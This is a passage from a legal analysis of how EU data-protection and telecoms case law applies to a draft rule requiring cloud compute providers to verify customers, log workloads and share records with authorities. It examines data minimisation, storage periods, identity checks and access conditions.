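All these conditions come from cases about telecoms data, and the Court has not said how far they apply to a cloud provider's records under the GDPR. In the Latvian tax case it cited *Prokuratuur* on the need for clear and precise rules, which supports extending at least part of the reasoning, but it did not require a judge to approve the tax office's request in advance. A court would probably look at what the records reveal, and login times and home IP addresses are much closer to telephone data than a company's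 monthly chip total is.

### Lighter conditions for identities

The police need much less justification to find out who a customer is. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted the names of people who had used SIM cards in a stolen telephone over 12 days. The Court did not consider this a serious interference, so the police could ask for the names even though the crime was not serious. *Prokuratuur* repeats the principle but limits it to requests made only to identify the user, where nobody can link the identity to information about the user's communications.

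In *La Quadrature du Net II*, the Court also did not require prior review when the French authority only looked up the name behind an IP address. It did require review before officials linked a repeat offender's name to the titles of works they had shared, because the titles might reveal something private.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, makes a similar distinction. It lets authorities order a service provider in another member state to hand over electronic evidence. They can demand subscriber data for any criminal offence, but most traffic data only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years or for certain listed crimes. It is unclear whether the regulation covers a company that rents out chips without storing its customers' data.

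By analogy, the police could use a register containing only the names of compute customers to investigate ordinary crimes, perhaps without a court order. The argument is weaker if the register also shows what each customer ran and when.

### When the police directive replaces the GDPR

Whether the Law Enforcement Directive applies depends on both the authority and its purpose. The GDPR normally covers a tax office when it assesses someone's tax, as in the Latvian case, but the directive may apply when the office uses criminal-law powers to investigate tax crimes. A provider or regulator needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to send data to the police.

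The directive has its own form of purpose limitation. In *Inspektor* (C-180/21, 2022), a Bulgarian prosecutor's office recorded a man's data because he seemed to be a crime victim, and later used them to charge him. The Court treated this as a new purpose, so the law had to authorise the later use, and that use had to be necessary and proportionate. When the same office used files to defend itself against his claim for damages, the GDPR applied instead of the directive.

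Neither law covers a state's own national security activities. The Court interprets this exception strictly. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima*, a case about drivers' penalty points, it limited the exception to activities that actually protect national security or belong to the same category. Calling a compute register a security measure would therefore not take it outside the GDPR.

### Three requests for one register

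Suppose an AI regulator keeps a register of large compute renters so that it can find unreported training runs. Each entry lists the customer's name, owners, contact person and total chip-hours per month. Most customers are companies, but a few are individuals. Three authorities ask for data.

The tax office wants the whole register every month to look for undeclared income. For entries about companies, tax law and the regulator's duty of confidentiality mostly determine whether the office can have them. For entries about people, the new purpose has so little to do with the original one that the office needs a law meeting the conditions of Article 23. A general power to demand information might be enough if the office gave reasons for requesting the entry of one person under audit. To obtain the whole register each month, the office would have to show why it needed every entry, and it seems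 unlikely to succeed. It is unsettled whether the Court's scale of objectives applies here, because the scale includes neither AI oversight nor tax collection.

The police want to know whether a murder suspect appears in the register, because a witness says he was running an AI business under another name. Murder is a serious crime under any definition, and the request concerns a single suspect. If national law allows the regulator to answer, it can probably confirm his identity without a court order. The Court has not decided whether disclosing monthly totals alongside his name would require stricter conditions, so a careful legislator would require a court order for those. If the police want to check his alibi against the time he logged in from home, they have to ask the cloud provider. *Prokuratuur*, including its requirement of prior review, would then apply by analogy.

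An intelligence service might ask for a complete copy of the regulator's register of large compute renters, to search for those with ties to a foreign government. National security is the most important aim the Court of Justice recognises, so the request would not fail because its aim ranks too low. The main uncertainty is whether EU law governs the transfer. In *Privacy International*, the Court held that EU law governs a duty on private companies to send data to intelligence agencies, but it has not ruled on a regulator that passes on its own register. If EU law applies, the service could argue that a list of large renters is far less revealing than a whole population's telephone records, but the law would still have to define when the service may have the list and what it may do with it. If EU law does not apply, the transfer must still comply with the national constitution and the European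 Convention on Human Rights.

### Access under the draft rule

Part (d) of the draft rule gives regulators and the police every record on request. It would almost certainly be unlawful, even if a court did not treat usage logs like telephone data. The Latvian tax ruling requires an authority to give a specific purpose and ask only for what it needs, and part (d) requires neither. If a court did treat the logs like telephone data and applied *Prokuratuur*, part (d) would also fail because it covers every offence, requires no suspicion or independent review, and does not provide for notice.

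The identity records from part (a) are the easiest to defend, because the police may need them to investigate ordinary crimes and the Court treats such requests leniently. The law would still have to name the authorities and the purposes and include safeguards against abuse. A legislator could fix part (d) by adding the missing conditions. But under *G.D.*, strict rules on access cannot justify keeping everyone's records, so adding those conditions would not make parts (b) and (c) lawful.

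## Limiting the data, the customers covered and the storage period

To make parts (b) and (c) of the draft rule lawful, a legislator would have to reduce the fields in the log, the number of customers it covers or the time the provider keeps it. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires limits on the fields and the customers, and its storage limitation principle requires a limit on the time.

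What is necessary depends on the purpose. Suppose the legislator has chosen the narrower purpose discussed above, finding unreported training runs above 10²⁵ operations.

### The necessity test

In *Mousse* (2025), the Court held that processing is not necessary if its aim "could reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights less. This test applies to every ground in Article 6 except consent, including legal obligation, which would be the ground for processing under a mandatory compute rule.

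The case concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online and required every customer to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, which found no breach. The company said it needed the title to address customers politely. The Court replied that the company could use a greeting that suits everyone, and that data is not necessary just because collecting it is common practice.

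SNCF Connect also argued at the hearing that it needed customers' titles because some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender, and staff who assist disabled passengers may need to know a passenger's gender. In *Mousse*, the Court held that this could not justify collecting titles from everybody, including people who travel by day and need no assistance. The company could ask only the passengers concerned. A compute rule that logs every customer to find a few very large ones has the same weakness.

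The Court also held that a customer's right to object later does not affect whether the data are necessary. A cloud provider therefore could not defend an overly broad log by offering to remove customers who object.

No law required SNCF Connect to ask for titles, whereas the draft rule would dictate what the provider logs. The question would then be whether the legislator needed to require those fields. *Mousse* does not decide that, but its reasoning should also apply to legislation. The Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), describes data minimisation as giving expression to the principle of proportionality, which Article 52(1) of the Charter imposes on legislators too.

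The legislator has to choose a less intrusive method only if that method works "just as effectively", so the legislator can reject one that would find only half of the unreported training runs. A court would still ask whether finding the other half justifies the extra intrusion, so the drafter should be able to say what each additional data field, customer or year of storage contributes.

### Which fields

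To identify an unreported training run, the regulator mainly needs to know how much computing a customer did. It also needs to know whether the computing was training and whom to ask about it. The table compares the fields in the draft rule, and some other telemetry, against these three needs.

| Record | What it adds to finding a large training run | When the provider would need it |
|---|---|---|
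| Customer's name, type and number of chips, hours | An upper limit on the size of any job | Routinely, as totals |
| Utilisation | A closer estimate of the operations performed | When a customer approaches the threshold |
| Power draw and network traffic | Signs of whether the job was training, and which machines worked together | When a customer approaches the threshold |
| Engineer's login | A person who can explain a disputed job | During an investigation |
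| IP address | Possible links between accounts that claim to be separate | When there is evidence of splitting |
| Exact time a job started | Very little, since daily totals are enough | Not for this purpose |

Billing data can rule out almost all customers. If a customer's total is below 10²⁵ operations, none of its jobs with that provider can have exceeded the threshold. The provider then has no reason to look further unless it suspects that the customer has split a run.

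Above the threshold, billing data may not show what a customer is using the chips for. A company that rents thousands of chips for three months may be training one large model, training several smaller ones, or running a public chatbot. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run has a recognisable pattern: the chips work at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data in specific ways, and little data passes to or from the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day.

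Finer telemetry from the machines can reduce the number of people investigated, which is a good argument for collecting it. Without it, the regulator might have to question every company that runs a popular AI service, along with its staff. Machine readings recorded under a company's name are usually outside the GDPR. Of the data collected, the GDPR mainly protects logins and IP addresses, which add least to the search.

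Telemetry can also help when a developer splits a training run. They might train a model for a month with one cloud company, copy the half-finished model to a second, and complete it with a third, so no single provider would see total computation above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer that runs thousands of chips at once stands out even if it leaves early. Data traffic in and out of the cluster can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

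IP addresses also have some value, because two accounts that always connect from the same address may belong together. This justifies comparing the addresses of accounts that could jointly reach the threshold, but not storing the address behind every job for five years.

The provider could also ask the customer first. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider might demand proof that the developer has notified the government before supplying enough chips for a reportable run. This could reveal a missing notification before training starts, and it would require only one document from the company and no record of its engineers. Some customers would lie about their plans, so the provider would still have to check. For less risky activities, Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough, and compare checks prompted by credible evidence to selective tax audits.

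Minimisation also requires data to be adequate, so it does not mean collecting as little as possible. For example, a log of chip-hours under a false company name would not help the regulator find the customer.

### Which customers

The size of the threshold determines how many customers the rule needs to cover. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the sum is:

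10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

A developer could reach that total with about 3,200 chips in 90 days. Someone who rents eight chips for a week uses 56 chip-days, about 0.02% of the total, and would need about a century at that rate to reach the threshold.

Providers do not publish how many customers they have of each size, but their capacity limits how many can be large. If a hypothetical provider with 100,000 chips and 100,000 customers rented out every chip all year, it would supply 36.5 million chip-days. At most about 126 customers, or 0.13% of the total, could reach the threshold of 290,000 chip-days that year. The real number would be lower because some customers rent far more than the threshold and many small customers use some of the capacity.

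The choice of fields determines how many people the log identifies. If each of the 126 companies has 50 engineers and the log includes their logins, it covers 6,300 people, compared with 126 if it lists one contact per company. Under the draft rule, the same provider would have records on all 100,000 customers and on the staff of its corporate customers.

A careful legislator would begin monitoring somewhat below the threshold, because a developer with efficient software may achieve more than 40% utilisation and need fewer chip-days, and another may split its run among several accounts. Monitoring from a tenth of the threshold, or 29,000 chip-days a year, would detect a run split into as many as ten equal parts. At most about 1,260 of the invented provider's customers could reach that level, still less than 1.3%.

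To find out who reaches the threshold, the provider has to add up every customer's use, including that of a doctoral student who rents one chip for an afternoon. This is the best argument for covering all customers, but it justifies only a running total of chip-hours for each account. For individual customers, even that total is a new use of personal data, which the law would have to authorise. The provider doesn't need to record where the student connected from or how hard her chip was working to calculate it.

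Given this purpose, the draft rule's lack of a threshold is very hard to defend. Whether a threshold would also make the retention "targeted", as the Court's telecoms rulings use the term, is a separate question.

### Dangerous work below the threshold

A threshold based on training assumes that dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Egan and Heim concede that this is not always true. Even in 2023, some much smaller models raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They still advise against a threshold low enough to catch every AI model, because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They would leave the smaller models to other safeguards.

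The threshold may also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, a simplifying assumption, a run that takes 290,000 chip-days today would take about 9,000 in five years. A hundred chips could do that in 90 days, and up to about 4,000 customers of the invented provider could rent that much in a year. Egan and Heim recommend regular reviews for this reason. They add that the threshold could rise if society became better at coping with AI.

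A more fundamental objection is that models can improve after training, as Goemans and colleagues describe. A small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers let it generate and combine many answers. Better software around a model also spreads easily, because anyone can copy a published method. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would.

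Lowering the threshold does not solve this problem. A threshold a thousandth as high would be 290 chip-days, or eight chips running for about five weeks. Many academic researchers would exceed that. The invented provider has enough capacity for all of its customers to exceed it, so the threshold would no longer guarantee that the rule left anyone out.

The legal weight of this objection depends on the purpose of the monitoring. If the regulator is looking for unreported training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the objection is irrelevant because the regulator isn't looking for smaller jobs. A threshold would find the large runs about as well as a log of every customer, so under *Mousse* the legislator would have to use the threshold.

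If the purpose is to find dangerous uses of AI in general, the threshold is clearly less effective than a broader log, so the necessity test does not by itself rule out the broader log. But the legislator would have to show that the broader log works, and a record of eight chips running for five weeks looks much the same whether the customer is designing a toxin or forecasting rainfall. The log might help the police identify the customer after an attack. Governments claimed the same benefit for blanket retention of telephone records, and the Court did not accept it as sufficient.

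A legislator could instead add narrower criteria. Heim and colleagues mention the type of training data, the scale of deployment, and how far the model can act without supervision. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The provider can estimate the scale of a deployment from the number of chips in use, so a second threshold could cover very large services. The provider cannot see what data a customer uses, however, and would have to rely on a declaration or a technical proof. These criteria would cover some risky work without covering every small customer, but an attacker with a few chips and a false declaration would still escape them.

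### How long

Part (c) of the draft rule sets a single five-year storage period for all records. Two judgments show how the Court treats storage periods, though both concern companies that were pursuing their own interests rather than complying with a retention law.

In *Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), usually called *Schrems v Meta*, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems objected to Facebook using data about him from other websites and apps to target advertising. The Court held that data minimisation forbids a company to base advertising on all the data it obtains "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the Court also repeated that a controller may not collect personal data in a general and indiscriminate manner, which is close to the wording of its retention rulings.

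The draft rule's five-year storage limit avoids the most obvious breach, but it applies equally to all types of data, from an engineer's home IP address to a company's chip total. Pinsent Masons' *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media networks' personalised ads* reports that a company must limit the period over which it collects data as well as the time it keeps them. A compute rule should therefore also say when detailed monitoring stops. If a company trains one large model and then goes back to renting eight chips, the provider should stop recording its utilisation and logins.

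*SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023) concerned a German credit agency, SCHUFA, that copied entries from the public insolvency register. The entries showed that a court had released someone from their remaining debts. German law required the register to delete them after six months so that people could make a fresh start, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years under an industry code that the data protection authority had approved. The Court held that the agency could not rely on legitimate interests to keep the entries after the register had deleted them. It observed that the longer a company stores such data, the greater the effect on the person and the stricter the requirements for keeping the data.

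An old usage log will rarely do as much harm as a record of an old insolvency, which can stop someone from getting a flat or a loan. The reasoning about insolvency records is still useful to a drafter. Once the legislature has decided that a record is no longer needed, a provider will struggle to justify keeping its own copy for longer. For example, if the law tells the regulator to delete a cleared customer's file after three months, the provider should not keep the same personal data for years in case they prove useful.

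The other rule concerns duplicate records. Even during the first six months, the German court had to check whether SCHUFA needed its own copy of data that anyone could consult in the register. SCHUFA argued that it could not answer its clients in time if it began collecting data only when they asked. The Court did not reject that argument outright, but it said that holding the same data in several places makes the intrusion worse. By analogy, a regulator that can quickly get a detailed log from the provider would need a good reason to keep a full copy too.

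The storage period for a compute log should follow from the time it takes to do the job. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could reach 10²⁵ operations with about 800 chips running for a year, so the provider needs to keep each account's monthly totals for about twelve months. The regulator then needs some time to compare the large totals with the notifications it has received. Neither step takes five years. A legislator could tie deletion to the outcome:

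| Situation | What the provider keeps | When it deletes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stays well below the threshold | Monthly chip totals | After 12 months, apart from ordinary billing records |
| Customer comes close, but a check shows that no run crossed the threshold | Telemetry and contact details used in the check | When the check ends |
| A run crosses the threshold and the developer has notified the regulator | Company name, dates and total operations | Personal details once the regulator has confirmed the match; the rest at the end of a fixed period |
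| A run crosses the threshold and nobody has notified the regulator | Records relevant to the case | When the investigation and any court proceedings end |

The strongest argument for five years is that a model may cause harm long after its training. If a system trained in 2026 contributed to a serious accident in 2030, investigators would want to know who built it. Identifying the developer is a second purpose, which the law would have to state. It requires much less data than part (c) would keep, such as the company's name, the dates and the size of the run. It does not justify keeping the student's record, because a leading model cannot be trained on one chip in an afternoon.

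Early deletion makes it harder to investigate a developer that may have fooled the provider's first check. The provider could keep the developer's totals for the regulator to re-examine and delete the logins and IP addresses. It could then no longer ask a particular engineer about a job that had seemed harmless. The legislator would have to accept this or show that such cases are common enough to justify keeping the logins and IP addresses.

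### Data protection by design

Article 25 GDPR requires controllers to build these limits into their systems, so that by default they process only the personal data needed for each purpose. This applies to the amount collected, the storage period and who has access. A provider could add up chip-hours automatically and send the regulator only company totals. If the provider needs to distinguish between engineers, it could pseudonymise their logins and use the key that links them to names only in an investigation.

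Confidential computing might one day let a company prove on request that a run stayed below the threshold, so the provider would not have to collect detailed telemetry. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already support the technique. But when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, such proofs were not yet fully tested in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models.

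The necessity test compares a measure with the alternatives available at the time. If these proofs become reliable and affordable, a rule that requires detailed logs may no longer be necessary, even if it was lawful when the legislator adopted it. The law should therefore let customers offer an equally reliable proof instead of the log, and require a review of the log's fields as well as the threshold.

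## Identity checks on compute customers

Part (a) of the draft rule requires providers to verify the identity of every customer that rents AI chips, and of that customer's owners. It has better legal prospects than the rest. The Court of Justice lets states order general retention of civil identity data even to fight ordinary crime, and EU law already requires banks, online marketplaces and domain name sellers to find out who they are dealing with. The main legal risk is that a know-your-customer file can easily contain more than civil identity data.

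### What the courts have accepted

According to the Court's press release, *Criminal offences that are not particularly serious may justify access* (2018), the investigating magistrate in *Ministerio Fiscal*, the case about the stolen telephone, refused to let the police identify the SIM card users. One reason was that Spanish law then allowed such access only for offences carrying more than five years in prison. The Court held that EU law permits such requests for any crime, because names and addresses would show who owned the SIM cards, but not whom they had called, when or from where.

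The case is weaker support for a compute register than it first appears. As the judgment itself notes (*CJEU Case C-207/16 / Judgment*, 2018), the Spanish court had not asked whether the phone companies were keeping the data lawfully. *Ministerio Fiscal* therefore settles when the police may look up a name. The authority for making companies store everyone's name comes from *La Quadrature du Net I* and from the remarks on SIM cards in *G.D.*

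In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held that Germany had not violated the right to private life by making phone companies store the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The vote was six to one, according to *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards* (2020). German law had required this storage since 2004, although the companies did not need the details for billing. The court considered the interference limited because the data contained nothing highly personal, recorded no individual calls, and could not be used to build a profile or track anyone's movements. The applicants were Patrick Breyer, who also brought the 2016 case about IP addresses, and Jonas Breyer. They compared the register with the data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland*, but the court answered that those rules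 had also covered traffic and location data.

In *Breyer v. Germany*, the Strasbourg court said it could not assess the storage of phone customers' data without considering who might use it. German law required phone companies to delete the records at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. It also defined which authorities could request the data. Each authority needed a separate legal power to make the request and had to erase any data it did not need. Requests in criminal cases required at least an initial suspicion. Part (d) of the draft rule has none of these limits, so *Breyer* cannot be used to justify part (a) while part (d) remains in its current form.

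Even those limits did not satisfy Germany's constitution. In May 2020, four months after the Strasbourg judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a later version of the rules on requests to phone companies because it did not consistently require a specific danger or a suspected offence. A national compute rule could likewise pass every European test and still fail under a national constitution. The Court of Justice may also be stricter than the Strasbourg court, since the Charter can give people more protection than the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court gave Germany some latitude because European practice varied, with 15 of the 34 states surveyed requiring companies to store prepaid customers' details.

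A list of customer names will help police solve fewer cases when it comes from a cloud provider than from a phone company, unless the cloud provider also keeps some record of use. A SIM register is useful because police often already have a phone number and need only the name. If someone launches a cyberattack from a rented machine, police may have the machine's IP address and the time, but the provider must check its allocation records to see which customer was using the machine then. If a dangerous model appears on the internet, police may have no lead to any account.

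### Identity duties already in EU law

Three EU laws require private companies to identify large numbers of people. Regulation 2024/1624 contains the new anti-money-laundering rules for banks and certain other businesses, which apply from July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on an earlier directive. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act covers online marketplaces, and Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers domain names. The table compares the three laws with the German SIM card rule and the draft rule.

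| Duty | Who is checked | What the company collects | How long it keeps the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks (Regulation 2024/1624) | Account holders, customers making large one-off transactions, and the people who own or control corporate customers | Name, place and date of birth, nationality, address, identity number where there is one; for companies, registration details, representatives and owners | Five years after the relationship ends; authorities can extend this in particular cases |
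| Online marketplaces (DSA, Article 30) | Traders who sell to consumers, but not the consumers | Name, address, telephone, email, payment account, trade register number, and a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification | Six months after the contract ends |
| Domain names (NIS2, Article 28) | Everyone who registers a domain | Name, email, telephone, the domain and its registration date | The directive sets no period |
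| Prepaid SIM cards (German law in *Breyer v. Germany*) | Everyone who buys a card | Name, address, date of birth, telephone number, contract date | Until the end of the year after the contract ends |
| Draft rule, parts (a) and (c) | Everyone who rents AI chips, and their owners | Not specified | Five years, with no starting date |

Outside banking, the identification duties that cover the most people require the least data. Under NIS2, anyone who registers a domain must give a name and contact details, but not a date of birth or a passport. Marketplaces collect identity documents only from sellers, each of whom could cheat thousands of buyers, and the smallest marketplaces are exempt. Banks collect detailed information on nearly everyone. This is justified on the grounds that criminals need banks to move money. The rules still allow lighter checks on low-risk customers.

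A compute rule would be easy to defend if it resembled the domain name duty, but one that resembled the banking duty would need evidence that renting AI chips is about as risky as opening a bank account. A company that rents 10,000 chips may pose that much risk, but it is hard to argue that someone who rents one chip for an afternoon does.

These laws show what the EU legislature considers proportionate, but the Court may disagree. It struck down the Data Retention Directive after eight years, as well as an important provision of the anti-money-laundering rules.

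### A public register of compute renters

A 2018 directive required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. Each entry gave the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and size of stake. Owners challenged the Luxembourg register, and one argued that publication increased his risk of being kidnapped.

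In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court struck down public access to the register. It found that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights, because an unlimited number of people could learn about their wealth and investments, and nobody can control such data once others have copied them. The Court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify even a serious interference, but held that public access was not strictly necessary. An earlier version of the law had admitted only people with a legitimate interest. The European Commission said this term was hard to define, but the Court replied that the difficulty did not justify admitting everyone. It added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest. The EU has since restored a legitimate-interest requirement.

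The judgment matters when a legislator wants outsiders to check who is training large AI models. It does not prevent companies from collecting owners' details or authorities from consulting them. A public register could probably list companies and their approximate chip totals, because in *Volker und Markus Schecke* the Court upheld publication for legal persons. Trade secret protection would limit the detail, since a sudden jump in chips can reveal a developer's plans to its competitors. If the register also named the companies' owners, or individuals such as the doctoral student, it would almost certainly fail a legal challenge. A legislator could instead let a journalist or safety researcher apply for particular entries by explaining why they need them.

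*WM and Sovim* also shows that ownership data differ somewhat from civil identity data. A record that someone owns 40% of an AI company reveals something about her finances, whereas a phone company's record of her name and address reveals almost nothing about them. A court may therefore expect more justification for the ownership data in a KYC file, even if only the provider and the regulator can see them.

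### The US proposal of January 2024

The most detailed know-your-customer text drafted so far for compute is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Its stated aims are to stop foreigners from using rented machines for cyberattacks, make it easier for law enforcement to request records, and protect national security.

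The proposal covers cloud infrastructure in general, including storage, ordinary servers and free trials, and sets no minimum size for identity checks. A company must find out whether each new customer and all its beneficial owners are American. If they all are, the remaining requirements do not apply. The law firm Steptoe points out in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that companies might have to apply most or all of the programme to every account holder, because they cannot know who is foreign before they check.

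A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The company must collect the same minimum information from foreign beneficial owners as from foreign customers. Taken literally, this includes the IP addresses of owners who may never log in.

The table applies the European categories to the proposed fields by analogy with the Court's rulings on telecoms and company ownership, because the Court has not classified any of these fields in a compute case.

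| Field | European category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, street address, email, telephone number | Civil identity data | They identify the customer without revealing what the customer did |
| Place where the customer will use the service | Uncertain | The customer states it in advance, but it may show where someone works |
| Beneficial owners | Identity data that need more justification | They reveal financial interests |
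| Card or account number | Probably more than civil identity data | It can lead to records of other spending |
| Cryptocurrency wallet address | More than civil identity data | On a public blockchain, anyone can see the wallet's transactions |
| Copy of an identity document, if the company keeps one | More than civil identity data | It contains a photograph and details that the company may not need |
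| IP address, with the date and time of every access | Activity data | It shows when and from where someone worked |

The last row, on IP addresses, would cause the most trouble in Europe. It would create a log of every login, which the bureau presents as a way to check that the same person still controls the account. A researcher who logs in three times a day on 200 days a year would generate 2,400 entries in four years, and the company would have to keep them all for at least two years after she closed the account or last used it. Under the Court's case law, general retention of source IP addresses is allowed only for fighting serious crime or if there is watertight separation from other data, but the proposal puts them in the same file as the customer's name.

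As Steptoe notes, American anti-money-laundering rules on customer identification do not require payment details or IP addresses. A European legislator could drop both from the identity check, and compute providers would still hold customer records comparable to a bank's.

French law separates these categories. Since 2021, telecoms and hosting companies have had to keep civil identity data for five years after the contract ends, but payment details for only one. They must keep technical data identifying the source of a connection for one year after the connection, and only to fight serious crime, prevent serious threats to public security and protect national security. The Court does not appear to have ruled on the five-year period.

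Some parts of the American text are less intrusive than the draft rule. The company may keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy. It must restrict access to the records to staff who need them. The department would receive the company's written procedures and figures such as the number of unverified accounts, but not every customer's file. A separate provision would require reports naming foreign customers who train certain large AI models.

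The proposal is not law, and the AGORA database of AI legislation lists it as proposed and not finalised in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The identity checks rest mainly on an executive order of January 2021, while the reports on AI training rest on an order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the 2023 order a working precedent for compute KYC and says that it imposed identity checks, but the order only instructed the Department of Commerce to propose them. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a different rule in November 2026, on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

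### Sensitive documents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objected in 2024 that identity checks would make customers hand over sensitive documents and create new privacy risks. The concern about documents is sound, because a provider that stores 100,000 passport scans gives thieves a reason to attack it, and a customer can't change her date of birth after a leak. Goemans and colleagues also cite ITIF for the view that identity checks are incompatible with privacy rules. That view is too sweeping as a description of European law, which allows identity checks on SIM card buyers and requires them for bank customers.

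Providers can reduce this risk by collecting documents from fewer people. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines four platforms that give customers access to AI models and finds that all of them already authenticate accounts and can trace requests to a customer, without full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Under its privacy policy, for example, Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in defined circumstances. A compute rule could work similarly, with the provider keeping ordinary account details for most customers and asking for documents when a customer approaches a threshold or gives contradictory information.

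Checking fewer customers would also save staff time. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that identifying one customer takes an employee 20 minutes on average. At that rate, the hypothetical provider would need about 33,000 hours to check all 100,000 of its customers, but about 420 hours to check only the 1,260 or so that could reach a tenth of the training threshold.

When an identity check is necessary, a digital identity wallet could remove the need to copy identity documents. The wallet is an app that holds verified facts about a person and lets her disclose one without the others. EU law requires every member state to offer one to its residents by late December 2026. In a common design, the state adds a random number to each fact, such as name, nationality or date of birth, and converts the result into a fixed-length code. It then signs the list of codes. When a customer shows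 her name to a provider, her phone sends the name, its random number and the signed list. The provider recalculates the code and checks that it appears on the list. It learns that the state has confirmed her name, but it cannot read her date of birth from the remaining codes.

Once most customers have digital identity wallets, a provider will find it harder to justify a full passport scan under the necessity test in *Mousse*. However, using a wallet is voluntary, so providers must offer another way to prove identity, and many customers from outside the EU will not have a wallet. A wallet also cannot show that the person who opens a company account is acting for somebody else.

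### Exemptions based on risk

Many companies that commented on the American plans asked for risk-based checks. In European law, a risk-based rule is easier to justify than a uniform one because it can spare customers who pose little danger. But the law has to say what counts as risk. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the US proposal gave too little guidance on what a compliant programme would contain. In Europe, such a lack of guidance would be a legal defect because Article 6(3) GDPR and the Charter require clear and foreseeable rules.

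The US proposal would also exempt a cloud company from the identity checks if the government approved its programme for detecting abuse. Such a programme looks for warning signs, including unusual account activity, and may respond by monitoring the account. When deciding, the government would consider whether the company voluntarily helped law enforcement and shared analysis with other companies. This exemption would work badly in Europe because it replaces collecting a name and address with monitoring behaviour, which European courts treat as the more serious interference. A European exemption should instead depend on the customer, for instance on how many chips it rents.

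### Easy evasion

Some commenters on the American plans predicted that identity checks would fail because malicious actors are skilled enough to get around them. They could use stolen documents or pay someone else to open the account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a refused customer can take the work to another provider or country.

The Breyers argued that people could evade SIM card registration by buying cards second-hand, abroad or under false names. The Strasbourg court answered that the possibility of evasion does not call into question a law's overall usefulness. In *Schwarz* (2013), a challenge to fingerprints in passports, the Court of Justice similarly held that the method did not have to be wholly reliable. It was enough that fingerprints significantly reduced the risk of border officials accepting the wrong person. A court would therefore be unlikely to find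 compute KYC unsuitable just because some people will evade it.

Evasion matters when a court asks whether the rule is necessary and whether its benefits outweigh the intrusion. If serious criminals can easily avoid a check, the provider will have accurate records mainly on honest customers. How easily they can avoid it depends on the size of the rental. Somebody with a stolen card may be able to rent one chip for an afternoon before the cardholder notices. Renting 3,000 chips for three months through a front company is much harder, because someone has to pay millions, sign a contract and answer questions from the provider's sales staff. The check is therefore more reliable for the few large customers a regulator most needs to know about than for the many small ones, which supports requiring it only above a size threshold.

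A threshold, however, gives customers more reason to split a large training run across accounts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that audits of each customer's computing would probably need a platform on which cloud providers share information. The proposed audits would report each customer's total computation to the Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors twice a year. Sharing records about individuals would interfere further with their privacy, so a European platform should begin with company names and totals. Providers could compare the owners of accounts only when several accounts might together amount to a large training run, so they would have no reason to exchange the student's details.

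### Whether part (a) would survive

Part (a) would probably fail as written, but a legislator could repair it more easily than the rest of the rule. It refers to "that customer's owners" without a minimum stake, so for a listed company it would cover every shareholder. Both the EU's banking rules and the American proposal generally start at a 25% stake, with an additional test for people who control a company in other ways. Part (a) also does not specify what information the provider must collect, which leaves room for passport copies and login records. Under part (c), the provider would keep everything for five years, but the rule does not specify when that period begins.

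The purpose of the identity check determines whether it may cover every customer. For investigating crimes committed with rented machines, the SIM card rulings reasonably support a duty to identify all customers, provided the file contains only civil identity data and the law limits access. Keeping that data for five years after the contract ends would be at the long end of existing practice, but within it. A check meant to find unreported training runs needs to cover only the customers whose chip totals come near the threshold.

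Under *Prokuratuur*, the lighter treatment also ends once somebody can link the names to information about customers' communications. Under the draft rule, the same provider would hold both the identity file and the usage log, linked by account number. Part (a) is therefore defensible only if the law keeps the file and the log apart, or if the log is itself lawful.

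## Mandatory logging of workloads

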